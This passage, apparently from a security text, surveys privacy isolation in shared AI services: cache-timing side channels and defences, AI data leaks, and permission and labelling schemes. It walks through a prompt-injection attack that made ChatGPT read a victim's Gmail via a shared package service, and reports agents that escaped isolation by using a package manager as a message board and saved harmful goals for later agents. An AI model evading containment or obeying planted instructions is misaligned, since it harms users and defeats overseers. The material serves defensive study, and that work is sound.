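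One rule, borrowed from file storage, is meant to use this by sharing a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, a single guess gives an advantage of only about 0.05. But an attacker with 20 accounts can send the text from all of them, which makes it shared. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send a request, the attacker can tell from the requests waiting behind it whether it was a hit.

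In principle, a single instance can have zero leakage. The provider simulates the scheduler, treating every hit on another tenant's text as a miss, and releases all output at the simulated times. This resembles StopWatch, except that the simulation does no real computation. The GPU skips the repeated work but then waits, so the provider may save energy but can't serve more customers.

The provider also doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so to be safe it has to allow for the longest plausible time in every step that might contain a hit. Suppose a full step takes 156 milliseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.5 per cent, or about 0.8 milliseconds. If every step might contain a hit, the extra waiting adds up to 68 milliseconds after about 87 steps, or 14 seconds. The service therefore loses as much time every 14 seconds as one 1,024-token hit saves, whether or not any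 hits occur.

Predictive mitigation, which releases output on a predicted schedule, had a similar result. At its most cautious setting on an idle engine, it kept the advantage for long hits below 0.1. But replies arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with account salts, so customers would have been better off without sharing.

### Isonomy and the miss twin

Isonomy, Sun and Xiao's own system, uses one cache for all customers and keeps nearly all the throughput of unprotected sharing. By default, it isolates every request from every other, even within an account. Requests can opt into a sharing group, such as one for each conversation. They then benefit openly from each other's cached text, while Isonomy hides any hit on text from outside the group.

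To do this, it releases the first token when the request's "miss twin" would have produced it. The miss twin is the same request, arriving at the same moment among the same traffic, but with its hidden hits turned into misses. The customer also pays the twin's price, so a hidden hit earns no discount.

The twin may belong on a different instance from the request. A gateway with cache-aware routing might send a hit to a busy instance that holds the text, but send a miss to an idle one. Isonomy therefore chooses the twin's instance based on load and on which text the request's own group has cached. The request can still run on the instance that holds the hidden text, but its release time depends on the twin's queue.

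To test how much this matters, Sun and Xiao built a simpler version that timed the twin on whichever instance the request actually used. They repeatedly took one of two instances out of service and sent guesses as it returned. The simpler version clearly leaked, with an advantage that could have been as high as 0.43. For Isonomy, the upper figure was 0.07, which was within measurement noise.

Isonomy can find the twin's release time in two ways. In prediction mode, it works out which steps the twin would have needed, estimates how long they would have taken, and adds a small random margin based on past errors. It releases the first token at the resulting time or when the token is ready, whichever is later.

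Suppose the prediction is 400 milliseconds and the margin is 15. A hit ready after 110 milliseconds and a miss ready after 405 both go out at 415. A miss that is not ready until 425 goes out at 425. Only late responses like this one reveal a miss, and the margin is large enough to make them rare.

Holding a finished token uses no GPU time, so the GPU can work on other requests in the meantime. The prediction mode therefore kept 98 per cent of unprotected throughput on both workloads, while account salts kept 95 per cent on the session workload and 80 per cent on the other. The prediction mode also isolates every request, which account salts do not.

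Customers wait longer with Isonomy than with unprotected sharing. On the session workload, Isonomy delayed hits by an average of 340 milliseconds and misses by 19. To bring the advantage down to 0.1 on recorded traffic, simpler rules such as holding every reply for a fixed time added an average of 0.83 to about 2 seconds per request, compared with about 0.17 seconds for Isonomy.

In the execution mode, when a hit skips 1,000 tokens of work, the engine reserves those 1,000 places in its steps and fills them with text from other waiting prompts, or with dummy tokens if it can't find suitable text. The steps then take as long as the twin's would have, so the first token is ready at the right moment without the engine having to predict the release time.

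This works well only if suitable requests are waiting. In the tests, the engine found none for nearly half of the reserved places, and throughput on the session workload fell to 48 per cent, which is better than with a salt for every request but much worse than with account salts. When Sun and Xiao made each conversation a sharing group, few hits remained to hide, and throughput matched that of unprotected sharing. The execution mode is mainly useful where the operator can't predict how long a step will take.

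Sun and Xiao measured leakage by timing guesses on two, four and eight instances. With hits of 7,168 tokens, the upper limits on the advantage were 0.19 to 0.25 for unprotected sharing and at most 0.051 for either mode of Isonomy. All of Isonomy's results were within measurement noise.

Mixture-of-experts models needed extra work, because the time a step takes depends on which experts the text activates. On one such model, the original execution mode left an advantage of 0.68 to 0.80. Sun and Xiao then adjusted both modes to allow for different kinds of text, and the results were within the noise.

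### Testing whether customers can see one another's load

These tests measured only the reply to the guess itself. Isonomy doesn't hide the time that a hit saves for the requests behind it. It relies on customers being unable to observe one another's load.

Sun and Xiao define load visibility as the advantage with which a customer's requests can tell whether another request is present at all. Let *V*(hit) be the load visibility of a guess that hits and *V*(miss) that of one that misses. Then

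advantage from other requests ≤ *V*(hit) + *V*(miss)

This is because a hit and a miss must look almost the same as each other if each looks almost the same as nobody sending the guess.

The condition can be tested without any cached text, so a provider can check it before it starts sharing. Sun and Xiao's test of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, described earlier, was of this kind. They sent four short requests just before the long or 64-token prompt and 16 just after. The table gives the upper limits on the advantage with which the short requests could tell the two prompts apart, all of them within measurement noise:

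| Service | One short request | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| OpenAI | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Google | 0.035 | 0.148 |

The long prompt's own first-token time revealed its length with an advantage of at least 0.76, so the extra work took long enough to measure. The largest value for one short request was 0.037, so if a hit is no easier to notice than the long prompt, that request's advantage in detecting a hit is at most 0.074.

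The short requests may rarely have reached the same instance as the long prompt, so Sun and Xiao repeated the test with requests that all began with the same cached text, which cache-aware routing might send to one instance. The results were again within noise, although the upper limit for a single short request at OpenAI rose to 0.138. An attacker with a more reliable way to reach a particular instance might still succeed.

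### Where each result applies

Isonomy's customers benefit from one another's text, because shorter queues let the same GPUs serve more people. On a large service, one hit changes the queues too little for anybody to detect, but the savings from many thousands of hits add up. This is consistent with the theorem that a visible benefit is also a signal, because the theorem's bound on the benefit grows with the number of accounts. A leakage of 0.001 per account limits the benefit from 10 accounts to 1 per cent of *R*, but sets no useful limit on the benefit from 10,000.

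The two papers also make different assumptions about the service. The theorem's measure of leakage covers every possible situation, including a server that the attacker has almost to themselves. Isonomy is meant only for services that pass the load test, and a service that passes may still leak an amount too small to measure.

A small service would probably fail the load test. Sun and Xiao measured Isonomy's throughput on two instances, but in *Where the Savings Go* they had detected hits through waiting requests on one, two and four instances with the same type of GPU. A small operator should use a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another. A large provider could consider Isonomy, but would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its routing or moved a model to fewer instances.

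## Stored chats, tools and shared context around the model

AI services surround the model with databases of stored chats, search indexes, notes from past sessions, and tools that run code or read a user's email. The protections inside the inference engine don't cover any of these. Someone who times cache hits has to guess a text before learning that another customer sent it, but the same text is usually also stored in a chat database, where one missing access check can expose all of it.

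### Missing access checks

Users of Meta AI can edit a prompt to get a new answer, and Meta's servers gave each edited prompt and its answer a number. In December 2024 the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia changed the number in a request and received another person's prompt and answer. According to Bouman's *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users*, the servers did not check whether the logged-in user was allowed to see the prompt and answer requested. Meta fixed the flaw on 24 January 2025 and paid Hodkasia $10,000. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

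Security engineers call this broken object-level authorization. The system checks who the user is, but not whether that user may access the requested object. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* describes a similar report about Lovable, a platform that builds software with AI. A researcher with a free account could see other users' source code, login credentials and chats. Lovable first replied that there had been no breach because the projects were public. It later accepted that users had expected only their finished applications to be visible. An earlier report of the problem had led to no action because the visibility of some of the data was considered intended behaviour. Programmers need the operator to decide who may read which data before they can write a correct check.

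302.ai, a relay that sells access to many providers' models, lacked a more basic check. Anyone on the internet could open its storage bucket of customers' files without logging in. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some of which contained home addresses and birth dates. Cybernews found the bucket on 2 August 2026, told the company on 11 August and saw that it was closed on 8 September. Cybernews had no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

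Some of those logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai. Every relay and application between the user and the model provider can keep its own copy of a chat, no matter how well the provider protects the copy it holds.

### Notes in a shared package service

ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated environments on OpenAI's servers. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, and none had direct access to the internet. But programs often need software libraries, so OpenAI let all the containers download them from one internal package service.

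On 8 September 2026 Check Point Research, part of a security company, reported that this service connected the containers after all. The packages it stored could carry notes in the form of named values. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that each container's credentials for fetching packages also let it write some of these notes. The researchers wrote a note from one account and read it from another moments later. Check Point, quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, called the result "a shared clipboard between containers". Data too large for one note could be split among several.

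This was a covert channel, so it needed a cooperating program at both ends. The attacker controlled one end and used prompt injection, planting text that a model will follow as an instruction, to make the victim's assistant act as the other. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver the text: a prompt that the victim pastes into a chat, a shared conversation that the victim opens, or a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction hidden in its settings.

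After that, the victim only had to send an ordinary message. The assistant answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's task from the package service, carried it out with the victim's permissions and left the result in another note. In the demonstration, it read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker. The only visible trace was a small label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after the assistant had read the mail, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026).

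The attack required the victim to take in the planted instruction first, so an attacker could not pick any account and read its mail. What the attacker could obtain depended on which applications the victim had connected and what they permitted. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point finished its report.

Read-only credentials would have closed this path without disrupting the containers, which only needed to download packages. A separate service for each account would also have closed it, but the same packages would have been stored many times. Even a read-only service might leak a little information through timing. If the first download of a rare package is slower than later ones, a fast download in one container could reveal that another had recently fetched it.

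OpenAI had already encountered a related problem in its own tests. According to IlSoftware.it, OpenAI described an incident in August 2026 involving experimental agents that were supposed to have little contact with each other or the internet. The agents found that they could write files to an internal package manager and used it as a message board. They later got internet access through it and reached systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. The two cases involved different flaws, but both support Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared mechanisms.

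### The confused deputy

The assistant in Check Point's demonstration had permission to read the victim's mail, but used it on a stranger's instructions. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time-sharing services.

Tymshare's compiler collected statistics on how people used it, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to alter that file, but the compiler had permission to write in the directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

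The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its directory, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that seL4 also uses. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. Users without a capability for the billing file could not supply one.

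A web browser can also be a confused deputy. In October 2026, *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) described how opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could expose a visitor's private chats. ChatGPT can display a small web page inside a conversation, isolated from the signed-in page around it. But a mathematics library on the signed-in page accepted messages without checking who had sent them, which let an attacker's code run on that page and request the visitor's chats. The requests came from the visitor's own session, so OpenAI's servers correctly accepted them. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought was low for something so serious.

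Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. The compiler received the user's file name separately from the name of its statistics file, so its programmers could attach a different capability to each. A model receives its user's request, a shared conversation and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. When it outputs a tool call, nothing in the output reliably shows which of those texts led to the call.

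### A model as its own reference monitor

Some services rely on a model to keep several people's information apart. A company might add an assistant to a team's group chat, give it access to calendars and private messages, and describe in its prompt who may know what. The arithmetic that keeps requests apart in a batch doesn't help here, because everyone's text is in the same request. Only the model's behaviour prevents it from revealing one person's secret in a reply to another, so the model has to act as a reference monitor.

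It meets none of Anderson's three requirements. It is not tamper-proof, because users' messages enter the same context as the rules and can influence how the model applies them. Nothing ensures that every reply is checked against the rules, since the secret is already in the context and the model can reply without checking. And nobody can completely analyse a program with billions of weights, so people have to rely on tests, which can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

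Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as gatekeepers for information such as a salary database. Simulated users asked for data over several rounds. Some were entitled to it, while others pretended to be. The interfaces had only one role for users, so the researchers had to mark who was speaking with names in the text. A privacy score measured how well each model avoided improper disclosure, and a utility score how well it served authorised users:

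| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |

The two models with nearly perfect privacy apparently achieved it by withholding a lot from people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 came closest to both protecting information and sharing it with the right people, but it occasionally let the wrong person in, which would count as a failure in an access list. Privacy also declined as conversations went on, whereas a conventional reference monitor gives the same answer however many times a request is made. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

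*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant would carelessly reveal private information when nobody was attacking it. The study used 562 generated workplace group chats in which the assistant spoke for one employee and had notes about that person, some of them private. For example, a colleague might ask whether the employee could take on extra work when the notes mentioned a chronic illness. A good answer would decline the work without mentioning the illness.

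GPT-5.5 disclosed private information in 49 per cent of the chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 per cent. Five smaller open-weight models did so in 58 to 69 per cent. The strictest privacy instructions reduced GPT-5.5's rate to 9 per cent, but the share of its answers that made good use of the notes fell from 82 to 66 per cent. Instructions that took the model through the decision step by step lowered the rate to 13 per cent and the useful share to 72 per cent. These figures may overstate the risk in ordinary offices, because in the main test nobody had told the assistant what the employee wanted to keep private, and the researchers counted any disclosure as a leak.

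Groups made the task harder. In a comparison that did include a note about what to keep private, GPT-5.5 leaked in 14 per cent of one-to-one chats and 27 per cent of group chats. Six of the seven models leaked more in groups. Part of the reason is that there are more judgements to get right. Five private facts and 20 recipients make 100 pairs, and a model that judged each pair correctly 99 per cent of the time would get them all right with a probability of only

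0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

if its errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the result less bad.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models direct questions about the chats, such as whether the group should receive a certain fact. Small models often lost track of who was present. Frontier models mostly misjudged what was suitable for the whole group, or leaked a fact despite answering every question correctly. In the second case, the model could judge correctly when asked, but nothing made it apply that judgement before replying, which violates Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

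### Permission checks before retrieval

Many assistants search a store of documents or notes and add the best matches to the prompt. If the store is shared and the search ignores permissions, one person's question can retrieve another person's text. A safer system keeps text out of the model's context unless the user is allowed to read it.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents retrieve another user's login from shared memory, and what they then do with it. They built a shared memory of 763 logins from 99 simulated users, from which an agent could retrieve five notes per task. The retrieved notes included somebody else's login for 84.7 per cent of the applications that the tasks needed, but agents rarely used it. In one test, DeepSeek acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs, or in 3 when the notes presented the logins as facts about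 the current user.

In a second experiment, designed to provoke mistakes, the researchers replaced one of the user's logins with another person's valid login and presented it as the user's own. Seven models each acted in the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, even though no attacker was involved. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine of the task's tests, which checked whether the purchase had gone through but not who had paid.

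So and colleagues divide the probability of harm into three factors:

*P*(harm) = *P*(exposure) × *P*(misuse given exposure) × *P*(harm given misuse)

In the second experiment, exposure was certain. DeepSeek misused the login in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 10 of those 31, so the probability of harm was 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or 29 per cent. Designers can reduce the second factor, misuse, by writing the owner's name into each note, just before or inside the login details. Across all the comparisons, this cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305. Naming the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back, and in one format the agents misused the login about as often as with no name.

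Dividing the store by user was the only measure that reduced the first factor to zero. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from the MemLeak experiments, in which separate stores, an ownership filter and a check of the retrieved text could each stop one user from receiving another's entries.

Removing forbidden documents after the search can leave the user with no results. Suppose Ben may read one document in ten, and the software finds the five best matches before it applies the filter. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the chance that none of the five remains is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. When So and colleagues applied a filter after retrieval, it stopped the misuse but left the agent with no notes in 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. A late filter can also leak information. If Ben sees that the software found five results and removed four, he learns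 that documents he cannot read match his question.

Filtering first avoids both problems, but the search index then needs up-to-date permissions for every passage. On Multics, changes to an access list took effect at once, but an index that copies permissions once a night would keep showing a document for hours after its owner withdrew access.

In a group chat, the software also has to check every member's rights, because everyone sees the reply. A safe search can use only documents that every member may read, which may be very few in a large group. *Harness-MU* (2026) builds a permission function into the software around a shared agent that returns 1 or 0 for each user and item, like a cell in Anderson's access matrix. Yang and colleagues caution against relying on a request filter alone, since the filters they tried helped some models much more than others.

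A permission function is ordinary code, so people can analyse it, it can run on every search, and the text of a prompt cannot alter it. But it controls only which text enters the context, not what the assistant does with that text afterwards. If Ana may read a contract, the function lets her assistant retrieve it, but cannot stop the assistant from following a planted instruction to email the contract to someone else.

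### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, continues the check after retrieval by separating instructions from data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads emails and documents to extract the values the program needs, but cannot use tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

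Suppose Ana writes, "Email my accountant the total from the latest invoice." The program finds the invoice, has the second model extract the total, looks up the accountant's address and sends the message. The first model fixes these steps before the second model reads the invoice. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward all Ana's mail to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it, but it can only return a false total.

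When the program combines two values, the result can go only to people who may read both:

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

| Value | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Invoice total | Ana, her accountant |
| Ana's salary | Ana, her employer |
| Invoice total as a share of her salary | Ana |

If Ana asks the assistant to send the last figure to her accountant, the interpreter will refuse or ask her to approve it. The more sources a piece of work draws on, the fewer people are allowed to read the result, so users of a strict system can expect many approval requests. People who approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

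On AgentDojo, which combines everyday tasks for agents with prompt-injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. It typically used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system. Some tasks also do not suit a program written in advance. If a user says "Do what the email from my manager asks", the first model cannot plan the steps without reading the email.

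FIDES, from Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), lets the model choose each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. Its labels record whether a text is trustworthy and who may read it. If untrusted text enters the planning model's context, FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as untrusted and can block actions such as sending email. To avoid this, the model can store a result in a variable without reading it, then have a separate model answer a narrow question about it. An answer chosen from *n* possibilities carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a hidden instruction can pass at most one bit through a yes-or-no answer and about ten bits through a number from 1 to 1,000.

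How much labels would have helped against Check Point's attack depends on how the instruction arrived. CaMeL would have treated a task fetched from the package service as data, so the task could not have added a step that read Gmail. But if the victim had pasted in the whole malicious prompt, the first model would have treated it as the victim's own request. The policy would then have had to stop the mail from reaching the package service, which it could do only if the service was labeled as readable by other accounts. A designer who believed that the containers were isolated might not have labeled it that way.

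Labels also miss some indirect signals. If a program fetches a public web page only when an email mentions an illness, the page's owner learns something about the email from the visit, even though the program never sends the email's text. A stricter mode of CaMeL applies the email's label to every step that depends on the email, which blocks more leaks but also blocks more legitimate work.

### Memory, adapters and training

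Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, but several features now write users' data into something that later requests read.

The simplest of these is memory, which saves notes from one session and adds them to later prompts. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents whose memories already contained planted content, and in most of them it influenced how they handled harmless requests in later sessions. The person who planted the content doesn't need to be connected when it takes effect. The damage is limited to one user if the memory is private, but spreads to others if it is shared. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes agents that researchers had given harmful goals. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one that ran on a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents used shared files instead.

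*Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that writing information to shared memory may keep or narrow the group that can see it, but must never silently widen that group. The rule for combining labels implies that a note summarising Ana's and Ben's sessions should be visible only to people who may read both sessions.

Adapters write data into weights, though not the shared ones. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one customer. If *x* is a token's row of numbers and *W* a table of shared weights, a common design replaces *xW* with

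*xW* + (*xA*)*B*

where *A* and *B* are narrow tables belonging to the customer. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a width of 16, *A* and *B* together contain 262,144, or 0.4 per cent as many. The engine can calculate *xW* for a whole batch at once and then add each request's own second term, so a thousand customers' adapters take about as much memory as four copies of *W*.

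The engine selects the adapter by an identifier sent with the request, and no hardware prevents it from selecting the wrong one. An adapter also changes the keys and values that the model computes, so vLLM includes the adapter's identifier in the prompt cache's hash. Otherwise, one customer's request could reuse results computed with another customer's adapter.

If a firm trains an adapter on documents from its legal, sales and personnel departments, the software can no longer apply each document's permissions, because the adapter's weights do not record which text each number came from. The firm can safely give access only to people who are allowed to read all the training documents. Training a separate adapter for each department would let more people use one.

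Training the shared model on users' chats extends the same problem to every customer. Models can memorise passages from their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, some containing people's names and contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 from ChatGPT with about $200 of requests. Such training text came mainly from the public web, but a model can memorise a private chat in the same way and may repeat it to a stranger months later.

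Differential privacy limits this mathematically. Let *D* be a set of training data and *D′* the same set without one record. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

*P*(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*)

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. This resembles noninterference with a tolerance, since it compares what happens with and without one person's contribution. It limits an observer's advantage in telling whether the record was in the data to

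(*e*^ε − 1) / (*e*^ε + 1)

which is 0.05 when ε is 0.1, 0.46 when it is 1 and 0.76 when it is 2. Practical methods add a very small probability that the bound fails.

Differential privacy limits each record's influence on training and adds noise, which makes the model worse. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-weight model trained with the privacy parameter ε set to 2. Google judged it about as capable as models from five years earlier without such protection. The guarantee covered each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose writing filled ten passages would have much weaker protection.

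Data is also harder to delete once a shared model has been trained on it. An operator can erase a stored chat or a memory directly, and can retrain one customer's adapter with modest compute. But the only sure way to remove a chat's influence from the shared weights is to train the model again without it. Text that someone may later want to withdraw is therefore better kept in a store with permission checks than in the weights.
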